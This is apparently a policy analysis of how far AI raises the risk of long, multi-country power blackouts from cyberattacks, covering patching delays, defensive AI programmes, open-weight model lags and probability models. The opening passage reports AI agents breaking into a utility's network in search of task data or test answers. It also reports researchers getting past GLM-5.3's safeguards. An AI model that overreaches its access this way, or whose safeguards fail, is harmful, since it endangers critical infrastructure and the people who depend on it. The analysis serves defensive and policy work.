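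The breach is much weaker evidence about attacks on grids. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of it, said that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). The agents broke in because they expected to find something useful for their task, and a blackout would help with few tasks. An agent searching a utility for data could still trip a power station by accident, but an agent looking for test answers would have no reason to keep the power off for a week.

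## Can defenders use AI to keep pace?

Governments, gangs and runaway agents all need a weakness to get into a network, and defenders can use the same AI models to find it first. Whether this makes grids safer depends on the offence-defence balance, a term from international relations for how hard it is to attack compared with defending. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) notes that people measure the balance in several ways, including money spent, damage done and the incentive to attack. For software flaws, the balance is easiest to think of as a race between attackers and defenders.

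The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, and install it on every device that has the flaw. The attacker has to find the same flaw, write an exploit for it, and reach one device that still lacks the patch. If the defender needs a time *T*<sub>d</sub> and the attacker *T*<sub>a</sub>, the device is open to attack for

$$T_{open} = \max(0,\; T_d - T_a)$$

Suppose an attacker and a defender each need a year to find the same flaw in a grid device. The attacker then takes three months to write an exploit, and the defender takes six months to install a patch, so the device is open to attack for three months. If AI cuts finding the flaw and writing the exploit to a day each but installation still takes six months, the device is open to attack for almost six months. Faster searching helps both sides, so installation, the slowest step, matters more than before.

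Publishing a patch can help attackers, who can study it to find the flaw it fixes. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested this on the Firefox browser with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Using about $1,000 of computing, the model built working attacks on six recent releases from fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Firefox users normally get a fix within weeks, but a substation controller may not get one for years.

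### Why defenders might win

Defenders can test their own systems before anyone attacks them. They have the source code or the network diagrams, and they don't have to hide. If AI companies restrict access to their strongest models, defenders can also use those models months before most attackers. The number of flaws left in any one product may also fall.

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) argues that when attackers and defenders both put in more effort, this often helps the attacker at first and the defender later. In a simplified version of the argument, a product has *N* flaws, each side independently finds a fraction *x* of them, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can then use *N* *x*(1 − *x*) flaws. This number rises until each side finds half of the flaws, then falls, reaching zero when both sides find them all.

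For grids, it makes a large difference whether patches reach the equipment. If only a fraction *f* of the patches get installed on a given device, the number of usable flaws becomes

$$E = N\,x\,(1 - f x)$$

For a device with 100 flaws:

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if all patches are installed | Usable flaws if half are installed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
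| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 50 |

When owners install half the patches or fewer, better searching by both sides always favors the attacker. The model is crude, partly because it gives both sides equal skill, although a defender with the source code and a newer AI model should find more flaws. But it explains how the same AI could make browsers safer and substations more vulnerable.

### Costs and mistakes

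Withers (2025) is more pessimistic in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Washington think tank CNAS. He accepts that AI has mostly helped defenders so far, but gives three reasons why this could change. First, if the best results require a lot of computing, defenders may be unable to afford it for everything they own, while attackers can concentrate on a few targets. Second, AI could run whole attacks at machine speed, which would make them more useful in a war. Third, attackers who don't mind collateral damage lose less when their AI makes a mistake.

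Cost looks like a smaller problem than it did in 2025. At GPT-6.2 Astra's typical cost on the Zero Energy range, a utility could test 100 networks of that size for about $17,000. Having engineers fix what the tests found would cost far more.

AI's reliability is a more serious problem for grids. A utility causes an outage if its AI wrongly disconnects a substation, whereas an attacker whose AI misreads a relay setting has only wasted an attempt. Utilities therefore have good reason to let AI look for problems while people decide what to change, but waiting for those decisions slows the defence.

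Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. His preliminary conclusion was that AI would strengthen some and weaken others, so there is no single answer to which side it would help. Several of the defenders' advantages on his list do not depend on finding flaws first. Defenders design the network, can monitor everything that happens on it, and can recover after an attack. Monitoring should work particularly well in OT, where machines exchange much the same messages every day and an unusual command stands out. The attackers' advantages on his list include their freedom to choose the time and target, and the defenders' need for reliability.

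These three analyses are compatible. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that defenders eventually win if they can find and fix all their vulnerabilities. Withers doubts that defenders have the resources to search for them all. The results from 2026 suggest that finding vulnerabilities is now easier than fixing them.

### Many flaws, fewer fixes

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview before models of that kind were available to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier. This was a success for defenders, helped by Mozilla's control of both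 the browser's code and its updates.

Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, was slower to improve. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects, and the model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 91 percent were real and 62 percent were serious. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws by the date of the update, and they had patched 75 (14 percent).

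Part of the reason was timing, since many reports were only weeks old and a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. But some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic had a reason for secrecy, because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, but the secrecy left outsiders unable to check most of the results.

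One of the patched flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. It would have let an attacker forge the certificates that devices use to verify what they are communicating with. The patch reaches a device with wolfSSL built in only after the manufacturer includes it in an update and the owner installs it.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to its AI security project, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* (2026). Four months later, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

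### Why OT is slow to patch

Utilities often keep relays and controllers for 15 to 30 years, sometimes longer than the manufacturer supports them. Installing an update can mean taking equipment out of service, and operators have to schedule this so that the grid can still survive losing another piece of equipment. They also have to test the update first, because a faulty one could disable the protection on a line. Some old devices will never get a patch. Others are designed to accept any command that reaches them, so there is no single error for an AI to find and correct.

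NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, requires owners of the more important grid computers to check for new security patches at least every 35 days. They then have another 35 days to install each relevant patch or write a plan for limiting the risk without it. A company can therefore take 70 days to install a patch and still follow the rules, or much longer under a plan. Nuclear power stations typically shut down to refuel every 18 to 24 months, so an update that needs a shutdown might wait that long. These figures are limits and schedules, not averages, and the patching rule does not cover the many smaller sites that NERC classes as low-impact.

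Patching matters less if attackers can't reach the device. In 2024, the security company Censys counted about 145,000 industrial control services that anyone could reach over the internet, more than 48,000 in the United States. Many of these run heating or ventilation in buildings, and the count does not show how many matter to a grid. Taking a controller off the internet is usually much quicker than updating it and also protects against flaws nobody has found yet.

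Many owners still don't do it, often because they have nobody to do the work. FDD's *7 Ways the U.S. Is Trying To Defend Its Water System* (2026) notes that 90 percent of the American water sector consists of small utilities serving fewer than 3,300 people each, with little money or expertise for security. *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support*, about a Cyber Readiness Institute pilot project, cites a US intelligence warning that far too many water utilities have outdated software, poor passwords and control systems exposed to the internet. Attackers can find these weaknesses without a frontier AI model.

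Many electric utilities are small too, but the owners of large power stations and transmission lines usually have security staff. For them, the main obstacle is the risk and delay of changing equipment that has to keep running.

### Help for utilities in 2026

At first, the new defensive programmes largely left out industrial equipment. Corman (2026), who founded a project to protect water utilities from destructive attacks, told a US House committee in May that Glasswing's early access included no manufacturer of industrial control systems.

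Anthropic addressed this gap in October with its Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which provides models, engineers and research to companies that protect OT. The partners include Hitachi, the OT security companies Dragos and Nozomi Networks, and Rockwell Automation, whose controllers at water utilities were attacked by hackers in July. *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) reports that several partners are already using Claude to fix flaws, but that it is unclear how they will test and install the fixes without disrupting utilities, or who will pay for the computing. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an assessment that such systems are "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

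OpenAI has a programme similar to Glasswing, called Daybreak. In September, it also announced subsidised access to its models for electricity providers, water systems and local governments (Axios, *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks*, 2026). Anthropic is offering American state, local and tribal governments a total of $15 million in Claude credits, with up to $100,000 for each of the smaller ones, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*. At $100,000 each, the money would cover 150 of the country's about 90,000 governments. The credits also don't pay for anyone to act on Claude's advice.

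Defenders may have to prove who they are before they can use these models fully. Anthropic's public models block most cybersecurity work, because a request to find a flaw looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or a defender. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access for security professionals who apply and qualify. A large utility can easily apply, but a town whose only IT worker is a part-time contractor may never do so.

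The US government's pilot, Project Watershed 250, is aimed at such towns. Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot* describes its launch on 31 August in Texas, the first state to take part. For six months, water utilities there can get free security and AI tools from companies such as Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare, according to Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026). The pilot runs until about the end of February 2027, so final results are not due yet. The most useful result would be the number of utilities that took their controllers off the internet and kept them off.

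Glasswing's published results give the number of software flaws that people found and patched, but not how many power stations or substations have installed the patches. The second number would be much more useful for judging the risk of a blackout.

### How much time restricted access buys

Restricting a model gives defenders a head start until attackers can get one as good. Open-weight models limit that head start, because anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best restricted models by about four months on short tasks and nearly seven on simulated networks. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

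Later that month, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a new model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release for download. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of 32 on average in The Last Ones, the simulated office network. GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open-weight models, had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

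The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best models wrote exploits that took full control for 20 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 did so for none. The length of the lead therefore depends on whether you count occasional or reliable success, and an attacker who wants dozens of sites to fail together needs reliable success.

GLM-5.3 appeared in August. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, finds that it scores about as well as the best restricted models did six to seven months earlier. That would put it somewhat behind Mythos Preview, which came out only four months before it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, treat the two models as more alike because both can build complete exploits without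 human help. They also used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts. They work at Anthropic, which sells a competing product, but Ament and colleagues' Firefox experiment supports their view that the model is dangerous.

Lawfare has published a more sceptical view of restricted access, which holds that open-weight models are already so useful to attackers that "the genie is out of the bottle". Its example is Kimi 2.5, which came about two months after the models it was compared with and was competitive with them on structured security tasks. But Kimi 2.5 was weaker at finding and exploiting flaws, where a head start matters most.

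A six-month lead helps some defenders a lot and others very little. The table assumes that the defender finds the flaw on the first day and that attackers can find it as soon as the lead ends.

| Defender | Time to fix | Position when a six-month lead ends |
|---|---|---|
| Browser maker with automatic updates | about 1 month | safe for 5 months already |
| Grid company that patches within NERC's time limits | up to 70 days | safe for almost 4 months already |
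| Power station that waits for a planned shutdown | 18 months | open to attack for another year |
| Owner of a device that nobody can patch | never | open to attack until the device is replaced or cut off |

If the lag stays at four to seven months, a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra will become available to download between about March and June 2027. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in ability, but a utility that plans its maintenance a year ahead should assume they will.

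### A dangerous period or a lasting change?

Anthropic calls the present an "interim period" in which people find flaws quickly but patch them slowly. It expects software to be far safer afterwards, because developers will catch flaws before release, and in *Expanding Project Glasswing* it hopes defenders will gain a permanent advantage. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, expects the rise in newly discovered flaws to level off, though only after a long time. He wrote after "Black October", a wave of serious disclosures that strained security teams, and took the strain as a sign that people were working hard on fixes.

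A permanent rise in risk is much worse than a temporary one. If AI added half a percentage point to the yearly chance of some disaster, the total added risk would be about 1.5 percent over three years and about 14 percent over thirty. A temporary rise calls for emergency measures that people can sustain for a few years, such as extra staff and restricted models, while a permanent rise calls for different equipment.

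For software that updates itself, a temporary rise is plausible. OT is different because new AI models keep arriving before owners have fixed the flaws found by the last ones. Suppose a stronger model appears every six months and finds new flaws in the same controller, and defenders always have a six-month lead over attackers. An owner who patches within six months is never exposed. One who takes nine months is exposed half the time, and one who takes a year or more is always exposed to at least one flaw. The exposure ends only when no new flaws are left to find in the controller or the owner starts patching within six months.

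Some weaknesses will not run out in this way. People will keep reusing passwords, opening malicious emails and setting up routers wrongly, and AI makes it easier for attackers to look for these mistakes. AI also lets defenders check their settings every day instead of once a year, which could matter more to a grid than finding another thousand flaws in its software. But a controller that obeys any command it receives will still do so in ten years, so someone will have to replace it or keep attackers away from it until it is replaced.

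## How much does AI raise the probability?

AI has made it easier to break into networks, and utilities are slow to fix the equipment behind them, but these facts alone don't give us a probability. To estimate how much likelier AI makes a long blackout in several countries, we need some idea of how likely one was before, and the obvious place to look is the record of past attacks.

### Eleven years without one

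Nobody is known to have caused a wide-area, long-duration outage with a cyberattack in the eleven years since hackers first cut power in Ukraine. If such outages happen at random, at a steady rate of *λ* per year, the chance of seeing none in eleven years is

$$P_{none} = e^{-11\lambda}$$

The chance of seeing no such outage in eleven years falls to 5 percent when *λ* is 0.27. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the record therefore rules out only rates above 0.27 a year, or roughly one outage every four years. This is a very weak limit, because even a catastrophic rate of one a decade would leave a 33 percent chance of eleven years without an outage. Lowering the upper limit to 1 in 10,000 a year would require 30,000 years without one.

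The calculation also assumes a constant rate, but AI may already have changed it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over AISI's simulated office network. There has been no long blackout in the eight months since then, but that rules out only rates above about 4.5 a year.

A single best guess has similar problems. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, gives 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* years without an event, which is 1 in 13 after eleven years. If we start counting in 1990 instead, the same rule gives 1 in 38, even though the grids and hackers are the same. A useful estimate has to come from the separate steps of an attack, because some steps happen more often than a complete attack and people can test others.

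### SaferAI's nine scenarios

SaferAI, an organisation that studies the risks of AI, used this approach in December 2025 for nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates the expected damage per year in dollars as a product of four factors:

$$\text{harm} = \text{actors} \times \text{attempts per actor} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

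An attack succeeds only if the attacker gets through every necessary stage, such as entering the network, moving around in it and doing the damage. The probability of success is therefore the product of the probabilities of passing each stage, given that the attacker has passed the earlier ones.

The researchers first estimated these factors for attackers without useful AI, mostly from reports of past incidents. They then asked how each factor would change if the attackers had an AI that could solve tasks of a given difficulty on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking contests, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that people reported to companies for a reward.

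Nine of 43 invited cybersecurity experts gave a best guess and a plausible range for each factor in one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. They discussed their reasons and then estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five different specialists, and one human expert checked the simulated answers for implausible values. The estimates were combined using Monte Carlo sampling, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each factor from an expert's range and multiplies the values together. This produces a spread of possible results instead of a single number.

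In two of the scenarios, some of the world's most capable hackers sabotage infrastructure. The typical target is a mid-sized electricity distributor with about 500,000 customers in one scenario, and a utility with 7 to 9 million customers in several US states in the other. In both, expected damage was higher with the AI of 2025 than without AI, and higher still with an AI that could solve every benchmark task. For the large utility, the simulated experts consistently thought that the AI of 2025 could not yet help much with sophisticated exploits, but that the stronger AI probably could. They expected AI to draw more attackers towards large targets, but the number of successful attacks grew less for large targets than for small ones.

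The AI of 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The researchers had left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference, which makes this high proportion less surprising. The estimated damage fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled hackers or slow them down. The experts lowered individual factors only slightly, but multiplying these small reductions produced a large one.

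The size of the increases is much less certain than their direction, and SaferAI advises against using the exact numbers to make decisions. In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts estimated, the humans expected much larger increases, sometimes more than ten times as large. The sabotage results came only from simulated experts, so they may be too low. But the human experts made odd estimates too. One seems to have ignored a factor's starting value and given a figure only a third as large.

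The study is also out of date on AI. Its "state of the art" was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55 percent of the Cybench tasks it attempted, and a version of OpenAI's Codex that solved 12.5 percent of BountyBench. Both models predate Mythos Preview and the Astra models. The study's setting in which an AI solves every task is probably a better guide to AI capabilities in late 2026, though neither benchmark tests whether a model can operate a substation.

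Even an updated version of the study would not estimate the chance of a long blackout in several countries. The largest outage it covers affects about 1 million customers in one country. The researchers did not model how defenders might respond, and they estimated average damage, not the chance that damage exceeds some extreme level. They also note that their method works poorly for new kinds of attack. Because the method multiplies the current number of attempts by the effect of AI, it gives zero for anything nobody attempts today. Week-long blackouts in several countries are close to that case.

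### Official likelihoods

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025), which gives likelihoods for national disasters, includes a scenario in which a cyberattack makes Great Britain's whole transmission system fail. In this official worst case, operators would reconnect a large part of demand within a few days, and full restoration could take up to seven days, although the register says a cyberattack could make recovery slower.

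The likelihood listed below this scenario, 5 to 25 percent over two years, is an average for all the register's cyberattacks on infrastructure, not the chance of a national blackout. The Cabinet Office's *Cyber attacks on infrastructure* (2023) lists nine attacks in that group, including ones on a retail bank, the health system and transport.

The chance of a national grid failure from any cause is lower. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes a national power outage as a "low likelihood but catastrophic" risk. The Record reported that the register's 2023 edition put the chance at 1 to 5 percent. The government assesses non-malicious risks over five years, so this is about 0.2 to 1 percent a year. Great Britain's grid has only DC ties to its neighbours, so a collapse there would not by itself spread to continental Europe.

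These figures are very uncertain. Chris Few (2026), in *Evidence to ESNZ Parliamentary Committee meeting of 3 June 2026*, notes that the register's error bar for a national grid failure runs from 0.2 to 25 percent. If that is also over five years, the yearly chance is between 0.04 and 5.6 percent. Few, who spent six years in cyber risk teams at the energy regulator Ofgem and the network company National Grid, thinks even this range may understate the uncertainty, because cyberattacks are not independent events and one advanced attack may lead to many more.

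The register's scale is also too coarse to measure what AI has added. The July 2026 edition includes new scenarios for cyberattacks on water systems, data centres and the police, each with a likelihood of 5 to 25 percent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. A risk could become five times as likely without leaving that band. The government's guide warns that AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch, but readers cannot tell from the scores whether this has raised the danger to the grid by a tenth or tripled it.

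### Insurers and forecasters

Insurers tend to publish the size of a possible loss, which is easier to estimate than its probability. Allianz's *Cyber-attacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) cites an estimate by Lloyd's of London that a major global cyberattack could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, 35 times the cost of GovAI's blackout scenario. Lloyd's modelled an attack on a financial payments system, without power cuts, so its estimate doesn't indicate how likely a blackout is.

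Lloyd's earlier scenario, *Business Blackout* (2015), did include a rough probability. It placed a cyberattack that leaves 93 million Americans without power within the one-in-200-year range that insurers must be able to withstand. That implies a chance of at least 0.5 percent a year, for a blackout of about four days in one country. The record since then cannot confirm or refute this estimate, because at exactly 0.5 percent a year, the chance of no such blackout in eleven years would be 95 percent.

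General cyberattack forecasts, such as the NCSC's for Britain, are of limited use here. In Allianz's survey of more than 3,000 risk managers, 47 percent chose a global internet outage as a plausible extreme event in the next five years, but that figure is not an estimate of the outage's probability.

Surveys are more helpful when they ask people to compare a world with a certain AI ability to one without it. Halstead and Righetti's survey on computer worms did this, and its estimate of a roughly threefold increase is a reasonable figure for attacks that depend mainly on finding a software flaw. A long blackout depends on much more than that, so AI could raise its probability by less, unless AI also helps with the other steps.

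### Five factors

A simple model can show how changes in several steps combine. Let the yearly rate of multi-country, week-long outages caused by cyberattacks be

$$\lambda = A \cdot a \cdot s \cdot m \cdot d$$

Here *A* is the number of attackers who could seriously try to black out a region, and *a* is the number of attempts each makes per year. An attempt blacks out a region with probability *s*, that blackout includes at least two countries with probability *m*, and a multi-country blackout lasts a week with probability *d*.

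Take five attackers who each try once in 50 years, and set each of the three probabilities at 10 percent. The result is

$$\lambda = 5 \times 0.02 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.0001$$

or one such outage in 10,000 years. These inputs are illustrations, and other people could defend very different ones.

The first two factors imply one serious attempt every ten years. The closest case since 2015 is probably the failed attack on Ukraine's grid in April 2022. One attempt in eleven years fits the assumed rate well, but it would also fit many other rates. With a single case, the 95 percent range for the true rate runs from about one attempt in 400 years to one every two years. The assumed rate could therefore be five times too low or forty times too high, even though this is arguably the easiest part of the model to check against history.

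Suppose AI doubles the chance that an attempt succeeds, because attackers understand each site better, and triples the chance that a blackout includes a second country, because they can prepare more sites at once. The rate of multi-country blackouts becomes six times as high. If AI also gives four times as many attackers the means to try, the rate becomes 24 times as high. If the number of attackers stays the same and defenders bring the success rate back to where it started, the rate is only three times as high.

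| Assumptions | Increase | Yearly rate | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% |
| AI doubles success and triples the multi-country chance | 6 times | 1 in 1,700 | 0.6% |
| AI also quadruples the number of attackers | 24 times | 1 in 420 | 2.4% |
| AI triples the multi-country chance, but defenders cancel the gain in success | 3 times | 1 in 3,300 | 0.3% |

Moderate changes in a few factors can therefore make the outage much more likely, but still unlikely in any given decade. We cannot tell from the record which row is right, because even at the highest rate in the table, the chance of seeing no such outage in eleven years would be 97 percent.

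The 24-fold increase is the hardest to defend, because it assumes the fifteen new attackers are as skilled and as willing to attack as the original five. People who can attack a grid only because AI helps them would probably fail more often than a leading state would. If they succeeded a tenth as often as the original five, the overall increase would be about eightfold, and most of it would come from AI making the existing attackers better.

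Willingness matters as much as skill. If AI gave a hundred criminal gangs the skill to black out a region but none of them wanted to, *A* would rise, the average value of *a* would fall, and the number of attempts would stay the same. Anyone who raises *A* because a new model is cheap and capable should also consider whether to lower *a*.

### What AI tests can and cannot inform

Most of the AI results of 2026 bear on the middle factor, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and only on part of it. To see how much they could change, split that 10 percent into three stages. Say that skilled attackers get into enough networks 80 percent of the time, then learn to operate the equipment 50 percent of the time, and then make the failures combine into a regional blackout 25 percent of the time:

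$$s = 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.1$$

An AI that always got in would raise *s* only from 10 to 12.5 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on the Zero Energy range is evidence about getting in, the stage where a capable state has the least to gain. A weak group might get in only 8 percent of the time, so the same AI could improve its chances more than twelvefold. AI would have to help with the equipment or with the behaviour of the whole grid to double a strong attacker's chances. The Booz Allen tests provide some evidence about AI's help with the equipment, but no published test covers the behaviour of the whole grid.

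In practice, attackers also seem to have used AI mostly in the early stages of an attack. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) studied more than 12,000 cases in which people tried to use AI in cyberattacks, in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. The examples they list for the final stage, when the hackers do what they came for, involve finding documents, copying emails and logging in to stolen accounts, and none involves machinery.

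The same researchers, at Google DeepMind, concluded that AI mainly made attackers faster and let them do more, without giving them fundamentally new abilities. That conclusion is now old. The model they tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 11 of 50 challenges and only 1 of the 12 hardest. Their criticism of AI testing has held up better. They found that tests concentrated on exploiting software flaws and often overlooked scouting a target, avoiding detection and keeping access. Those skills would determine whether an attacker could keep access to dozens of sites until the day of the attack.

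The number of attempts on power grids depends mostly on politics. The UK government's *Reshaping cyber regulation in downstream gas and electricity* (2026) reports that the NCSC dealt with 204 nationally significant cyber incidents in a year, up from 89 the year before. AI may explain part of that rise, but the rise began before the strongest models of 2026 existed, and the count includes attacks on all sorts of organisations. Many attackers want data or money, and their numbers could double without any increase in attempts on grids.

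SaferAI's human experts had the same difficulty with ransomware. Some argued that the hardest part of getting into ransomware is being accepted by an established gang, and that AI does not make this easier. Others thought newcomers might work alone. The experts also disagreed about whether existing gangs would want to carry out many more attacks, since this could attract the police. Across the scenarios, the number of attempts per attacker was never the factor that changed the estimated risk most, so even the simulated experts did not expect AI simply to multiply attacks.

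The low cost of running many copies of a model is the AI evidence relevant to the chance that a blackout includes a second country. Otherwise, that chance depends on which grids are synchronized and which weaknesses their equipment shares, as in the common-cause model. A country could halve the chance by replacing a widely used type of controller, a change that AI benchmarks would not measure.

Published AI tests provide almost no evidence on the last factor, whether the power stays off for a week, so the model leaves its probability at 10 percent in every row. The length of the outage depends on spare transformers, backup batteries, trained crews and whether operators can restart the grid while hackers interfere. AI may still affect this factor, and if it doubled this probability as well, the sixfold increase would become twelvefold.

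| Factor | What AI evidence can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | how cheap and available capable models are | how many people would want a blackout |
| Attempts per attacker | how much time each attempt takes | war, retaliation and politics |
| Chance of a regional blackout | how often models get in and operate equipment | how the grid and its operators respond |
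| Chance it includes two countries | how many sites an attacker can work on at once | shared grids and shared weaknesses |
| Chance it lasts a week | almost nothing so far | spares, restart plans and crews |

Some of these factors would also change without AI. Chris Few warns that as wind and solar replace conventional power stations, the British grid has less spinning machinery to steady its frequency. An attacker then has to disrupt less generation before automatic equipment starts cutting off customers. A forecaster who attributed the whole difference in risk between 2020 and 2030 to AI would overestimate AI's effect.

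### Errors that go together

Multiplying averages gives the right answer only if the factors do not rise and fall together. Imagine an even chance that AI turns out to be very good at managing large operations. If it is, the chance of a regional blackout, the chance that it includes two countries and the chance that it lasts a week are each 19 percent. If it is not, they are each 1 percent. All three still average 10 percent, as in the model, but the average of their product is

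$$\frac{0.19^3 + 0.01^3}{2} \approx 0.0034$$

and not 0.001. The outage is then 3.4 times as likely as the model implies, about once in 2,900 years instead of once in 10,000, although nobody has changed their average estimate for any single factor.

There are good reasons to expect such links. An AI system that can coordinate an attack on fifty substations could probably also work in a second country and react when operators try to restart the grid. Utilities that fail to notice an intruder may also be bad at removing one. A war would make attempts more likely and could leave neighbouring countries with less power and fewer spare parts to share.

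The links can also make simultaneous failure less likely. Each additional attacker makes it more likely that somebody gets caught early, prompting utilities everywhere to search their networks. A blackout in one country might lead its neighbours to disconnect their control systems before the attacker could strike them too. But these responses take time, which an attack planned for the same minute in several countries would not allow.

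Errors can also be linked because the same person estimates every factor. Someone who is too impressed by AI will probably set them all too high, and someone who distrusts it will set them all too low. SaferAI allowed for this by taking all the values in each random draw from the same expert, so a pessimist's estimate was never combined with an optimist's. This preserves the disagreement between experts in the result, but it cannot correct a mistake they all share.

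The difference this makes is large. Suppose that each of the five factors could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product could be wrong by a factor of about

$$3^{\sqrt{5}} \approx 12$$

in either direction. The illustrative rate of 1 in 10,000 could then be anything from 1 in 860 to 1 in 120,000. If all the errors have the same cause and point the same way, the factor is 3⁵, or 243, and the range widens to between 1 in 41 and 1 in 2.4 million.

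The relative increase due to AI is less uncertain than the rate itself, because it does not depend on factors that AI doesn't affect. If the chance that a blackout lasts a week is 1 percent instead of 10, the rate without AI falls to 1 in 100,000 a year, but doubling an attack's chance of success and tripling its chance of affecting several countries still makes the rate six times as high. Given the evidence from 2026, an increase of three to six times is easier to defend than one of 24 times, because it does not require many new attackers as capable as leading states. But it assumes that AI can help with equipment and with coordination at many sites at once. If AI helps only with getting into networks, a strong state's chances would hardly change, and the increase could be well below threefold.

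## How should this change the priority given to infrastructure resilience?

Backup radios and black-start plants give some protection against storms and accidents as well as hackers. To decide how much to spend on them, a government needs to estimate the chance of a long outage from all causes combined. AI raises only the risk from cyberattacks, so even a large increase in that risk can raise the total only slightly.

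### Cyberattack's share of the total

Suppose that cyberattacks make up a share *c* of the total risk before AI, and that AI makes them *m* times as likely. The total then grows by a factor of

$$1 + c\,(m-1)$$

If cyberattacks account for 10 percent of the risk of simultaneous, long-lasting grid failure and AI makes them five times as likely, the total risk rises by 40 percent. If they account for half, the same increase triples the total.

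| Cyberattacks' share before AI | Total risk if AI triples them | Total risk if AI makes them five times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | up 2% | up 4% |
| 10% | up 20% | up 40% |
| 50% | doubles | triples |

Two people who agree completely about AI can still disagree about how much priority to give infrastructure resilience, because they disagree about whether storms cause nearly all long outages.

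Nobody knows what share of long blackouts hackers cause. Johansmeyer cites a count of 34 very long blackouts from 1965 to 2015, and hackers are not known to have caused any of them. If hackers had been causing one in ten, the chance of finding none among 34 would be about 3 percent. But the count stops in the year hackers first cut power in Ukraine, so it is a poor guide to the share today. Storms rarely leave tens of millions of people in two countries without power for a week, so cyberattacks may cause a larger share of multi-country outages than of long outages in general.

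Severe space weather is the natural hazard most like a coordinated attack, because it can affect many countries at once. Eruptions on the sun disturb the Earth's magnetic field, which drives currents through long power lines. The UK's National Audit Office reports that in 2025 the government put the chance of a severe event within five years at 5 to 25 percent. It mentions only localised power cuts in Britain, so most of that 5 to 25 percent shouldn't be counted as the chance of a national blackout. The Record reported a 1 to 5 percent chance of the whole transmission system failing, but that figure combines cyberattack with other possible causes.

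Cyberattacks' share of all long multi-country outages depends on how often other causes produce them. At the illustrative rate of one such outage from cyberattacks in 10,000 years, cyberattacks account for about a tenth of the total if other causes produce one every 1,000 years, and half if other causes produce one every 10,000 years.

### What a higher risk is worth paying for

Suppose a country can expect a $100 billion blackout once every 1,000 years, for an average loss of $100 million a year. If cyberattacks account for a tenth of that, they cost $10 million a year. If AI makes them five times as likely, their part rises to $50 million and the total to $140 million.

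The value of a measure that prevents a fifth of the loss from any blackout has risen from $20 million to $28 million a year, and the value of one that prevents a fifth of the loss from cyberattacks alone has risen from $2 million to $10 million. Both gained $8 million a year, although the general measure rose by only 40 percent while the cyberattack measure is now worth five times as much. If they cost the same, the general measure is still the better purchase.

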